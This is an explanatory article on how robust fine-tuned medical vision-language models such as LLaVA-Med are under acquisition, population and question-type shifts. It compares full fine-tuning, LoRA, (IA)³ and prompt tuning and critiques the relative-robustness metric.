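# How robust fine-tuned medical vision-language models are when real-world data shift

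## Medical visual question answering and the shifts it meets

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes a medical image and text as input and produces text. One of its main uses is visual question answering (VQA), which means answering a written question about an image. The image may be a chest X-ray, a single slice of a CT or MRI scan, or a microscope picture of tissue, and the question may be as simple as whether a lung looks normal. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *SLAKE*, expected doctors to use such systems for a second opinion and patients to use them to learn about their health.

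Developers usually fine-tune a VLM before using it for this work, which means training it further on a fairly small collection of clinical images with questions and answers. The model will then encounter cases that differ from that collection, such as images from another scanner, younger patients, or questions about something the collection left out. Robustness is the extent to which the model maintains its performance despite such differences. To measure it under controlled conditions, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024), in *SURE-VQA*, fine-tuned the same models repeatedly, each time holding out one recognisable group of cases (such as all the X-rays or all the women) and then testing on that group.

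### From radiograph to answer

One of the two models in that study is a version of LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM from Microsoft. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) built it from LLaVA, a general-purpose VLM, and kept LLaVA's three parts: an image encoder, a projection and a language model. One of their examples, which shows what each part does, pairs the question "What is shown in this image?" with a chest X-ray from a patient's second day in hospital, with a breathing tube in place.

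The image encoder turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). According to the review *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), LLaVA-Med's encoder is the ViT-L/14 network from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The network cuts an image into square patches 14 pixels wide, which is what the 14 in its name refers to. Liu, Li and colleagues adopted an input size of 336 by 336 pixels for the later LLaVA-1.5, and at that size a radiograph becomes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder produces one vector for each patch, and because the network compares patches with one another, each vector also contains some information about the rest of the image.

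The language model cannot use these image vectors directly, because it works on vectors that represent pieces of words, which have a different length and meaning. The projection converts the image vectors into a form the model can use. In the original LLaVA-Med, it is a single matrix W that maps each image vector z to a new vector h = Wz with the same length as a word vector. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small multi-layer network instead. After this step, the vectors for the radiograph and the vectors for the question's words form a single sequence.

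The language model, which has about seven billion weights in the original version, reads the sequence and computes a probability for every word piece that could come next. It adds one piece to the sequence, computes again, and goes on until it produces a marker that ends the answer. Written out, the probability of an answer with word pieces a₁, a₂, … is the product over t of

P(aₜ | image vectors, question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

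LLaVA-Med described the example radiograph as a chest X-ray with patchy infiltrates (areas of increased opacity) in both lungs. This was close to the caption in the source article, which describes ground-glass opacities throughout the lungs. But the formula doesn't require an answer to depend on the image vectors. The sequence also includes the question, and a language model may find a probable answer from the question alone.

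Li and colleagues trained the model in two stages, keeping the image encoder frozen in both. In the first, they trained only the projection, using 600,000 captioned images from PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles, to align the image vectors with the words for what the images show. In the second, they trained both the projection and the language model on questions and answers about 60,000 images: chest X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans, microscope slides, and unmagnified photographs of organs and tissue. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, wrote these questions and answers from the captions and article text, without access to the images. The two stages together took less than 15 hours on eight graphics processors.

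Kahl and colleagues used LLaVA-Med 1.5 and, for comparison, the non-medical LLaVA 1.6. According to Microsoft's model card for *llava-med-v1.5-mistral-7b*, the articles that supplied the training images may contain too many positive findings and extreme cases to represent other biomedical data. This caution applies to everything below.

### Closed and open questions, and the need for fine-tuning

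Medical VQA datasets mix closed-ended questions, which offer fixed options such as yes or no, or CT or MRI, with open-ended questions, which leave the wording of the answer free. In *SLAKE*, a radiology dataset by Liu, Zhan and colleagues, "Does the picture contain liver?" is closed, and "What diseases are included in the picture?" is open, with "Lung Cancer" as the expected answer for one image. Both kinds can cover the same subject. For example, the templates of *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a large set of CT and MRI questions, cover the same anatomy with "Is the {anatomy} visible in the image?", "What anatomical region is shown?" and an instruction to select the correct region from a list.

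Older systems chose every answer from a fixed set of known answers. Liu and colleagues followed this approach when they built SLAKE, and made sure that every answer in the test set also appeared in the training set. A VLM has no fixed set of answers and writes free text for both open and closed questions. Li and colleagues handled closed questions by listing the candidate answers in the prompt.

LLaVA-Med has already had medical training, but Li and colleagues argued that some clinical settings need a highly accurate model made for one dataset, and they fine-tuned it separately on each of three datasets. Fine-tuning also teaches the model what form the answers should take. Without it, LLaVA-Med describes a radiograph in full sentences, while the expected answer in SLAKE is often a single word such as "Chest" or "CT". Fine-tuning can change all the weights or only a small number of added ones,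 and Kahl and colleagues compared these methods.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fine-tune a model and the data the model receives later. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) define it using the joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y is the thing to predict from it. A shift exists when external causes, such as a different scanner or a different group of patients, make this distribution differ between training and testing. They add a variable Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly and which the image measures imperfectly. Including Z makes it possible to locate the point at which a change enters.

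In an acquisition shift, P(X | Z) changes, so the same body yields a different image because of a change in the scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol or type of imaging. In a population shift, P(Z) changes because the patients differ in age, sex, ethnicity, genetics or habits, and so in anatomy. In a manifestation shift, P(Z | Y) changes, meaning that a given disease appears differently in the body. *RadEdit* (2023), which uses the same classes to stress-test imaging models, distinguishes the last two by specifying that in a population shift, the change in anatomical appearance does not come from what the model has to predict.

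Real cases mix these shifts. Castro and colleagues imagine a clinic with ordinary 1.5-tesla MRI machines using a model trained on 3-tesla research scans, mostly of older patients. The images differ in quality, which is an acquisition shift. The clinic's patients also have a different spread of ages, and therefore different brain sizes and rates of each tumour type, which Castro and colleagues count as a population shift. Their scheme also includes prevalence shift (a change in how common each diagnosis is) and annotation shift (a change in how people label the same image).

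The survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) divides shifts more coarsely, grouping differences in scanners, protocols and patient populations under "covariate shift", in which P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The finer division is worth keeping because Castro and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from it. When people derive the label from the image, a predictor learned on one population remains valid for another, as long as the training data cover the range of variation in the new population. They offer no guarantee beyond that range. Training a model on one group and testing it on another, with no overlap between them, may not meet this condition.

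In VQA, the input includes text as well as an image, so the questions can change while the images stay the same. The scheme does not cover this kind of shift. The questions can change in subject, as when a model fine-tuned on questions about shape and colour is asked about size. Kahl and colleagues tested changes of this kind. The questions can also change only in wording. *Bridging the Semantic Gaps* (2025) examines whether medical VQA models answer consistently when a language model has rephrased the question.

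### Three datasets

SLAKE has 642 radiology images: 282 CT slices, 181 MRI slices and 179 X-rays. Of these, 219 show the chest, 201 the abdomen, 140 the head, 41 the neck and 41 the pelvic cavity. Experienced doctors chose, amended or wrote the questions, which fall into ten content types such as organ, position, abnormality, colour and size. Some require outside knowledge, such as which organs in the image belong to the digestive system. Liu and colleagues also balanced the answers. They asked "Is this a study of the abdomen?" about abdominal and non-abdominal images equally often, so that a model could not score well by always answering yes.

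The full set has 14,028 question-answer pairs in English and Chinese, and most later work uses the English part. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) gives the official split of the English part as 4,919 pairs for training, 1,053 for validation and 1,061 for testing. Kahl and colleagues used slightly fewer, with 4,866 for training, 1,043 for validation and 1,050 for testing.

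OVQA comes from orthopaedics, the treatment of bones and joints. According to Xiamen University's *Building Real-World Benchmarks for Medicine Research* (2025), it has 19,020 question-answer pairs on 2,001 images (1,410 CT images and 591 X-rays) from electronic medical records. Half of the images show hands, and the others show legs, chests and heads. About two thirds of the questions are closed-ended, and three quarters of those are yes-or-no questions. Typical questions include "Are there any fractures?" and "What organ system is pictured?", according to the scoping review *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows* (2025). Kahl and colleagues dropped closed questions that had more than two options or did not state their options, and kept 16,794 pairs.

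MIMIC-CXR-VQA is far larger and contains only chest X-rays. It first appeared in *EHRXQA* (2023), a project on answering questions from health records. *MIMIC-Ext-MIMIC-CXR-VQA* (Bae, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) describes 48 question templates, such as "Is there ${attribute} in the ${object}?", which a program fills with a finding and a body region. GPT-4 then supplied about 16 paraphrases of each template. The dataset has 377,391 combinations of image, question and answer. Some questions ask for a yes or no, some for a choice between two options (where "both" or "neither" may be right), and some for a complete list, such as every abnormality in the left lung. The list questions pose a difficulty that few questions in SLAKE do.

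A program extracted the labels behind the answers in this dataset's training and validation sets, while four radiologists corrected the test set's labels by hand. The test set's 13,793 questions cover only 500 images, or about 28 questions per image.

The datasets also differ in how often questions repeat. Kahl and colleagues counted 960 distinct questions among the 13,492 in OVQA's training set and 579 among the 4,866 in SLAKE's. In MIMIC-CXR-VQA, nearly half of the 290,031 training questions are distinct.

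### The seven splits

Kahl and colleagues made seven splits from these datasets. In each split, the model is fine-tuned on one part of the data and then tested on two sets. The in-distribution set has new cases of the same kind as the fine-tuning data, and the out-of-distribution set has cases of the kind withheld from fine-tuning. Relative robustness is the out-of-distribution score divided by the in-distribution score. A case in the table is one image with one question and its answer.

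| Dataset | Fine-tuning data | Withheld for the shifted test | Class of shift | Fine-tuning cases | In-distribution test cases | Out-of-distribution test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | CT and MRI | X-ray | Acquisition | 3,448 | 689 | 1,779 |
| SLAKE | All questions except organ size | Organ size | Question type | 4,581 | 994 | 56 |
| OVQA | Hand, chest and head | Leg | Manifestation | 8,755 | 1,044 | 5,350 |
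| OVQA | All questions except organ system | Organ system | Question type | 11,924 | 1,420 | 237 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Men | Women | Population | 147,790 | 7,277 | 6,120 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | White patients | Patients of other ethnicities | Population | 171,593 | 8,101 | 3,713 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Patients over 60 | Patients under 40 | Population | 155,941 | 6,686 | 2,076 |

The shifted test sets vary greatly in size because of how Kahl and colleagues assembled them. When they withheld X-rays from training, they could test on the 1,418 X-ray cases in SLAKE's original training set as well as the 361 in its original test set. They did the same with the leg images in OVQA. When they withheld a type of question, they tested only on cases from the original test set, because each image has many questions and the model may have already seen an image from the training set with a different question. This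 left 56 questions about organ size, so a single answer changes the score by almost two percentage points. These 56 are further split into closed and open questions.

The age test's 2,076 cases also come from only about 75 radiographs, if the questions are spread evenly over images. Kahl and colleagues excluded patients between 40 and 60 from this split to leave a clear gap between the groups. In all three patient splits, they left out cases whose records lacked the relevant detail.

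Some of the class labels fit better than others. Castro and colleagues list the type of imaging among the causes of acquisition shift, so the split between X-ray and CT or MRI fits that label. But this split also changes the view and the body region. Every CT and MRI image in SLAKE is a cross-section of the body, while an X-ray flattens the whole depth of the chest into one picture. The X-rays all show the chest, and the CT and MRI images mostly show other regions. The leg split is a manifestation shift only in a loose sense, because a leg fracture involves a different part of the body rather than the same disease appearing differently in a new population.

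The gender split changes some of the answers as well as the anatomy, unless questions about gender are removed first. Three of the 48 MIMIC-CXR-VQA templates ask about the patient's gender, and they account for about 3% of the test questions. If the fine-tuning set contains only men, the correct answer to "What is the gender of this patient?" is always the same.

In all seven cases, "out of distribution" means different from the fine-tuning data, not necessarily new to the model. For example, the X-ray split withholds chest X-rays from fine-tuning, but LLaVA-Med's earlier medical training included them.

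### Within a dataset and between hospitals

All seven are within-dataset shifts, in which the researchers withhold a naturally occurring group of cases and test on it, using real, unaltered images. The advantage is control, since on MIMIC-CXR-VQA the question templates, labelling method and hospital stay the same while the patients change. The underlying images, from *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), are all of patients who came to the emergency department of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

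In a between-hospital shift, the test data come from a different institution than the training data. The SLAKE X-ray split includes a small shift of this kind, since SLAKE's X-rays come from a US National Institutes of Health collection and its CT and MRI images from two other public sources. But a change of hospital is usually a separate and less controlled test, because several classes of shift occur at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) tested image classifiers on chest X-rays from Stanford and a second institution, and found differences in both the equipment and the patients.

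The mix of diagnoses can differ just as much. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* reports that 33.3% of the training images from the Boston hospital are labeled "no finding", compared with 8.85% of those in CheXpert, the Stanford collection. For airspace opacity, the figures are 22.4% and 49.4%. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so part of these gaps may reflect how the radiologists at each hospital write. If a model fine-tuned in Boston loses accuracy at Stanford, we cannot tell from the drop alone whether the scanners, the patients, the case mix or the labels caused it.

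## What each fine-tuning method changes in the model

Full fine-tuning changes the model's existing weights, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes them and trains a small number of added parameters. Kahl and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with three PEFT methods: prompt tuning, LoRA and (IA)³. They did not test adapters, a PEFT method that appears in other robustness research.

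All these methods share one training objective. For each example, the training program takes the probabilities that the model gave to the word pieces of the correct answer and computes the loss

L = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | image vectors, question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

The loss is small when the correct word pieces had high probabilities. The word pieces of the question do not count towards it. The program then calculates how L would change with each trainable number θ, and moves that number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

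θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ.

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Current optimisers also rescale each step according to recent gradients. The fine-tuning methods differ in what θ contains.

### Full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, θ contains the weights themselves. The language model inside LLaVA-Med 1.5 is Mistral 7B, judging by Microsoft's name for the release. Mistral 7B has 32 layers and about 7.2 billion weights. Each layer has an attention block, where every position in the sequence collects information from the positions before it, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. Both blocks consist mainly of large matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every entry in them.

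Training every weight takes a lot of memory. With the usual optimiser, each weight is stored along with its gradient and two running averages. At two bytes each for the weight and gradient and four for each average, seven billion weights need about 84 gigabytes. In *LLaMA32-Med*, Dong, Ge and colleagues (2026) needed only about 20 gigabytes to adapt a general-purpose VLM to medical VQA, because they updated less than 2% of its parameters.

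### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning freezes the whole model and trains a few artificial input vectors. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, write the ordinary input as a matrix X with n rows, one for each vector in the sequence, and d columns. The method places a trainable matrix P with p rows on top of it, so that the language model receives

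[P; X], with p + n rows.

The rows of P have the same width as word vectors but need not correspond to real words. Training optimizes these rows, and later positions can attend to them as they would to a written instruction such as "answer in one word". The rows affect the output only through frozen matrices, so prompt tuning can redirect what the model already computes but cannot change the computation in any layer.

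### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, works inside the layers. It freezes a chosen matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A compresses an input x to r numbers, and B expands them to the full output width. The correction therefore has only r independent directions, however large W is. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, a developer can compute W′ once and store it in place of W, so the finished model runs no slower than before.

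The constant α scales the correction. Kahl and colleagues set α to twice the rank r, so the factor α/r was 2 at every rank they tried.

### (IA)³

(IA)³ stands for "infused adapter by inhibiting and amplifying inner activations". Activations are the numbers that pass through the model as it processes an input. The method multiplies some of them by trainable factors:

h = l ⊙ (Wx),

where l is a trainable vector and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Every entry of l starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. An entry of 2 doubles the corresponding activation, and an entry of 0 removes it.

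In its standard form, (IA)³ rescales three sets of activations in each layer. Two are the keys and values in the attention block. The keys determine how much attention a position receives, and the values carry the information it passes on. The third set is inside the feed-forward block. Rescaling the output of a weight matrix W has the same effect as multiplying each row of W by its own constant. If the pre-trained model already has an activation that responds to cloudy patches in the lungs, (IA)³ can strengthen it. Unlike LoRA, it cannot combine activations into a new one within that step.

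### Adapters

An adapter is a small network inserted between existing layers. In simplified notation, it computes

h = U σ(Dx) + x.

The matrix D reduces x to a smaller width, σ is a non-linear function, and U restores the original width. Adding x at the end preserves the original signal, so the adapter only needs to supply a correction. D and U resemble LoRA's pair of thin matrices, but the non-linear function between them prevents a developer from folding the adapter into W, so the adapter adds computation to the finished model.

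Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of adapter on a model that combines CLIP's image encoder with a small language model. Separate adapters for four tasks together made up 12.22% of the parameters, while one adapter shared by all four made up 4.18%. They also tested Compacter, which saves parameters by building the adapter's matrices from products of smaller ones, and Hyperformer, which does so by using a shared network to generate the weights of every adapter.

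### Parameter counts

The methods differ widely in how many parameters they train. For example, the matrix that computes attention queries in Mistral 7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 4,096² = 16,777,216 weights. For this matrix, LoRA at rank 64 trains 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 parameters, or 3.1% as many. An adapter that narrows to 64 numbers has the same count, apart from small bias terms. One (IA)³ vector for the matrix's outputs has 4,096 entries, or 0.02% of the matrix's weight count.

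Prompt tuning trains prompt vectors rather than parameters for individual matrices. Eighty vectors of width 4,096 have 327,680 parameters for the entire model, fewer than LoRA at rank 64 trains for this one matrix.

| Method | One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Whole language model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | about 7.2 billion |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | about 42 million |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 524,288 | about 168 million |
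| LoRA, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | about 671 million |
| (IA)³ | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Prompt tuning, 80 vectors | none | 327,680 |

The right-hand column is calculated from the dimensions of Mistral 7B, assuming that LoRA is applied to all seven matrices in each layer and that (IA)³ has its standard three vectors per layer. Applying LoRA to the attention matrices alone would require about a third as many parameters. Even so, LoRA at rank 64 trains hundreds of times more parameters than (IA)³ or prompt tuning, though all three are called "parameter-efficient".

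### Which parts of the VLM change

A VLM also has an image encoder and a projection, and the name of a fine-tuning method does not show whether they were trained. Kahl and colleagues do not say in their paper whether they trained the image encoder, and it isn't clear from the README they published with their code. The README documents options for LoRA, (IA)³ and prompt tuning, but none for full fine-tuning.

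LoRA fine-tuning probably changed the language model and left the image encoder as it was, and it may also have changed the projection. The usual training code for LLaVA models attaches LoRA to the matrices of the language model and skips the image encoder and the projection. The README of Kahl and colleagues also lists a saved file for trained weights outside the LoRA matrices. In LLaVA training, this file normally contains the projection, but the usual code writes it even when there are no such weights to save, so the file doesn't prove that the projection was trained.

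Full fine-tuning is harder to define because the term's meaning varies within the LLaVA family. LLaVA-Med's training updated the whole language model but kept the image encoder frozen. LLaVA 1.6's training also updated the encoder, at a very low learning rate.

Developers can also adapt the image encoder by accident when they use LoRA. According to *Creating language model only Lora Config*, a discussion on the Hugging Face forum, the company's fine-tuning library, PEFT, selects matrices by name, and some matrices in the image encoder of Google's Gemma 3 have the same names as those in the language model. A developer who specifies only the names will therefore adapt both.

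If the image encoder stays frozen, it produces the same vectors for a radiograph before and after fine-tuning. Training can then change only how the rest of the model uses those vectors, so it cannot recover a detail the encoder did not capture.

### Two expectations about small updates

Training fewer parameters could plausibly make a model more robust. In the SLAKE split that withholds X-rays, for example, the fine-tuning data contain no X-rays, so full fine-tuning could overwrite what LLaVA-Med learned about them in its earlier medical training. A small set of trainable parameters added to frozen weights has less capacity to do this or to memorise a small dataset.

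Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2026) adapted the image encoder of a medical VLM with low-rank updates and a few examples. In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, they report better robustness to corrupted images without a loss of generalisation across imaging types. Because they used low-rank updates and few examples together, the result cannot be attributed to the small number of updated parameters alone. The image corruption was also artificial.

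The opposite expectation is equally reasonable. If the pre-trained model lacks a skill that the clinical task requires, a method that can only rescale activations or add input vectors may be unable to supply it. The model may then learn something easier, such as the most common answer to each question, and perform poorly on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

Chen and colleagues' results on everyday photographs do not consistently support either expectation. On VQAv2, a general VQA dataset, full fine-tuning reached 66.75% accuracy and a single shared adapter reached 65.35%. When the images were corrupted, full fine-tuning kept 84.9% of its accuracy and the adapter kept 85.8%. On GQA, a second dataset, full fine-tuning kept 89.2% and the same adapter kept 82.5%. Across their experiments, training more parameters did not reliably make models more robust, and sometimes made them less so.

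The first expectation is weak because it relies on the number of trained parameters to measure how much the model changes. LoRA limits the rank of the change to W but not its size, so a large enough BA can overwhelm the frozen W. Something like this seems to have happened in some of the tuning experiments for SURE-VQA.

### The hyperparameter sweeps

Hyperparameters are settings a developer chooses before training, such as the rank and the learning rate. Kahl and colleagues chose them by training with every combination from a short list and comparing the scores on each dataset's validation set, which is separate from the training and test data. They tried ten combinations for LoRA, eight for prompt tuning and three for (IA)³. With two base models, three datasets and three random seeds (different random starting points for the same setting), this made 378 training runs, each lasting three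 passes through the data.

Gemma, a language model from Google, scored the answers. It marked closed-ended answers right or wrong, which gives an accuracy between 0 and 1, and rated open-ended answers from one to five stars. The table shows the mean scores for LoRA on SLAKE with the medical base model.

| Rank | Closed-ended accuracy at 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Open-ended score at 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Closed-ended accuracy at 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Open-ended score at 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
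|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.83 | 4.29 | 0.82 | 4.27 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 4.31 | 0.73 | 4.25 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 4.33 | 0.51 | 2.92 |
| 128 | 0.84 | 4.34 | diverged | diverged |
| 256 | 0.83 | 4.31 | diverged | diverged |

At the lower learning rate, raising the rank to give sixteen times as many parameters changes the accuracy by no more than 0.02, so even rank 16 does not seem to limit what the model can learn on SLAKE. At the higher learning rate, accuracy falls as the rank rises. At rank 64 it is 0.51, about the same as guessing between two options, and the open-ended score varies widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.41. At ranks 128 and 256, the loss became unstable and the runs produced no usable result.

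Fixing α/r at 2 probably contributes to this. Each additional rank adds another term to BA, and a constant α/r does not shrink the sum to compensate. One step at a given learning rate can therefore change the layer's output much more at rank 128 than at rank 16.

The other datasets follow the same pattern. On OVQA, accuracy at rank 64 is 0.85 with the lower learning rate and 0.66 with the higher one. On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, training at rank 64 already diverges with the higher learning rate, and training the medical model at rank 256 diverges with both.

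(IA)³ needs a much higher learning rate and works well only in a narrow range. On SLAKE with the medical model, its closed-ended accuracy is 0.63 at a rate of 0.003, 0.83 at 0.03 and 0.65 at 0.3. Prompt tuning is the least sensitive of the three. With 40 to 100 vectors and rates of 0.03 or 0.3, its accuracy on the same task stays between 0.76 and 0.82. Results vary more between seeds at the lower rate, with standard deviations of up to 0.06.

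### Limits on a fair comparison

Kahl and colleagues ran these sweeps on each dataset's full training set, including the groups they later withheld. Those groups included X-rays, which make up 29% of the training cases in SLAKE, and leg images, which make up 35% of those in OVQA. The final models did not train on the withheld cases, but those cases influenced the choice of rank, learning rate and number of prompt vectors. A hospital preparing for an unforeseen shift would have no such cases, so the out-of-distribution scores may be slightly too high.

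The effect is probably small. For (IA)³, the rate of 0.03 gives the best accuracy in all six sweeps, across three datasets and two base models, so leaving out the X-rays probably wouldn't change the choice. For LoRA at the lower rate, most differences between ranks are about as small as those between seeds. All three PEFT methods also had the same advantage, so the comparison among them is largely unaffected.

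The sweeps also ranked settings by average performance across all groups, and two settings with equal validation scores might behave differently when the data shift. For example, LoRA might be more robust at rank 16 than at rank 128, but the published sweeps cannot show this. The README of Kahl and colleagues gives an example run at rank 128 and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the SLAKE split that withholds organ size. The main study compares one good setting of each method, and its results do not necessarily hold at other settings.

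The comparison with full fine-tuning is less reliable because Kahl and colleagues report no learning-rate sweep for it. A tenfold change in the learning rate lowered the score of LoRA at rank 64 from 0.84 to 0.51 on SLAKE, and nothing suggests that full fine-tuning is less sensitive. In the split that withholds X-rays, the fully fine-tuned medical model scored only 0.57 on in-distribution closed-ended questions, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for the PEFT methods, but a respectable 4.09 on open-ended ones. (IA)³ showed a similar pattern in its sweep when the learning rate was too high, scoring 0.65 on closed-ended questions and 4.24 on open-ended ones. A poor learning rate could therefore explain full fine-tuning's low score as well as a flaw in the method could, although the similarity isn't proof because the two results come from different methods and data. Full fine-tuning also had only one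 run per split, against three for each PEFT method, so we can't tell how much its scores would vary by chance.

Giving every method the same settings would not solve the problem. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a study of fine-tuning robustness on general VQA datasets, used a learning rate of 0.001 for all its methods and applied LoRA only to the attention weights. In Kahl and colleagues' SLAKE sweeps, the best rates for the medical model ranged from 0.00003 for LoRA to 0.3 for prompt tuning, so no single rate would have suited both.

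## How robustness is measured and where the measures mislead

Kahl and colleagues summarise the effect of each shift as relative robustness (RR). They took the formula from Chen and colleagues, who write it as a loss:

RR = 1 − (P_I − P_O)/P_I,

where P_I is the in-distribution score and P_O is the out-of-distribution score. The fraction is the share of the original score that the model loses. Writing 1 as P_I/P_I turns the formula into the simple ratio of the two scores:

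RR = (P_I − P_I + P_O)/P_I = P_O/P_I.

An RR of 0.75 therefore means that the model kept three quarters of its score.

RR exceeds 1 whenever a model does better on the shifted set, although Chen and colleagues describe it as running from 0 to 1. On SLAKE's closed-ended questions, LLaVA 1.6 without fine-tuning scores 0.56 on CT and MRI and 0.75 on X-rays, an RR of 1.34. LLaVA-Med, also without fine-tuning, falls from 0.60 to 0.31. Neither model had seen any SLAKE training data, so these ratios reflect how well each set of questions happens to suit each model, not a departure from the training data. Some of that effect carries over into the RR of a fine-tuned model.

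### A high ratio from a weak start

The SLAKE split that withholds X-rays shows the main weakness of RR. On closed-ended questions, the fully fine-tuned LLaVA-Med falls from 0.57 to 0.48, an RR of 0.84. With LoRA it falls from 0.88 to 0.45 (RR 0.51), and with (IA)³ from 0.85 to 0.64 (RR 0.75). By this measure full fine-tuning is the most robust of the three, even though (IA)³ scores higher both before and after the shift.

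Full fine-tuning and LoRA finish only three percentage points apart on the X-rays. Nearly all of the difference in their RR comes from the denominator, the starting score, which was 31 points higher for LoRA. If full fine-tuning had also started at 0.88 and still finished at 0.48, its RR would have been 0.55. A hospital choosing between the two for X-rays would have little reason to prefer either, and (IA)³ would beat both by at least 16 points.

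Chen and colleagues had the same problem with prompt tuning, which reached only 44% accuracy on VQAv2, far below full fine-tuning. They did not report RR for any method with very low performance. Kahl and colleagues kept full fine-tuning in their ranking, although its score of 0.57 is lower than the 0.69 from always giving the most frequent training answer.

### Three other measures

The simplest alternative is the absolute drop, P_I − P_O, which is 0.09 for full fine-tuning, 0.43 for LoRA and 0.21 for (IA)³. It favours full fine-tuning even more, because a model that starts barely above chance has little room to fall.

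Another approach is to subtract what a model could score without any skill. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, did this for MedGemma, a medical VLM from Google, and for Gemma 3, the general model behind it. Both models sorted small microscope images of bowel tissue into nine classes, first in one collection and then in a second from different patients. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 35.2%, which is an RR of 0.87. Always naming the most common class would have scored 14.3% on the first collection and 18.6% on the second. The share of above-majority accuracy that MedGemma retained is therefore

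(0.352 − 0.186)/(0.406 − 0.143) = 0.63.

Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Its RR is also 0.87, very slightly higher than MedGemma's before rounding, but it retained only 58% of its above-majority accuracy, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. MedGemma's decline looks smaller when measured by errors, which rose by only 9% because it was already wrong on most images.

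Kahl and colleagues do not report the majority rate for the X-ray questions, but 0.5 is a reasonable substitute if most of the questions have two options. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both end up below 0.5, so neither retains any of its margin over that baseline. (IA)³ retains 0.14 of its original 0.35 margin, or 40%.

The most common answer can be correct far more than half the time, though. In *GRASP*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a shifted test set in which the answer to 93% of the yes-or-no questions is "no". A model that always answers "no" would have 93% accuracy. They therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases, which would be 50% for such a model.

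The third alternative compares a model with other models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, argue that accuracy on the standard test is a confounder, because better models usually do better on shifted data too. They imagine one model that falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and another that falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second has the higher final accuracy, but it may still be less than we should expect from a model that started at 0.90. They define effective robustness as

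ρ = P_O − β(P_I),

where β(P_I) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach. To estimate β, they fitted a line to 78 ordinary image classifiers, after converting the accuracies to log-odds.

We can roughly estimate effective robustness on SLAKE by fitting such a line to the eight X-ray results from Kahl and colleagues (four fine-tuning methods on two base models). A model that starts at 0.85 should then reach about 0.59 on X-rays. (IA)³ reached 0.64, so its effective robustness is +0.05. The table compares the measures for LLaVA-Med. We calculated its last two columns from the published scores.

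| Method | CT and MRI | X-ray | Absolute drop | RR | Share kept above 0.5 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.84 | none | −0.01 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.34 | +0.03 |
| LoRA | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 | none | −0.15 |
| (IA)³ | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.40 | +0.05 |

The effective robustness figures are only illustrative. The line is fitted to just eight models, including the ones being evaluated, and explains about 30% of the variation in X-ray accuracy. Taori and colleagues' lines explained 83% to 100% on comparable shifts. They also chose test sets with carefully checked labels, so that an ideal model would have no large accuracy gap between them. Nobody has shown that an ideal model would have no large gap between the two halves of the SLAKE split.

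Taori and colleagues use "relative robustness" differently, to mean the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention produces. With fine-tuning as the intervention, LoRA raises LLaVA-Med's X-ray accuracy by 0.14, from 0.31 to 0.45, and lowers LLaVA 1.6's by 0.07, from 0.75 to 0.68. A hospital arguably most wants to know this change, but RR doesn't measure it.

### A scale that starts at 1

The open-ended scores run from one star to five. A completely wrong answer still earns one star, so RR can never reach zero.

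The effect is largest when scores are low. In the OVQA split that withholds questions about organ systems, the fully fine-tuned LLaVA-Med falls from 2.98 to 1.25 on open-ended questions. The RR is 0.42, which sounds as if the model kept over two fifths of its ability. If we measure from the bottom of the scale instead, it keeps

(1.25 − 1)/(2.98 − 1) = 0.25/1.98 = 13%.

Even a model that got every shifted question wrong would have an RR of 1/2.98 = 0.34 here.

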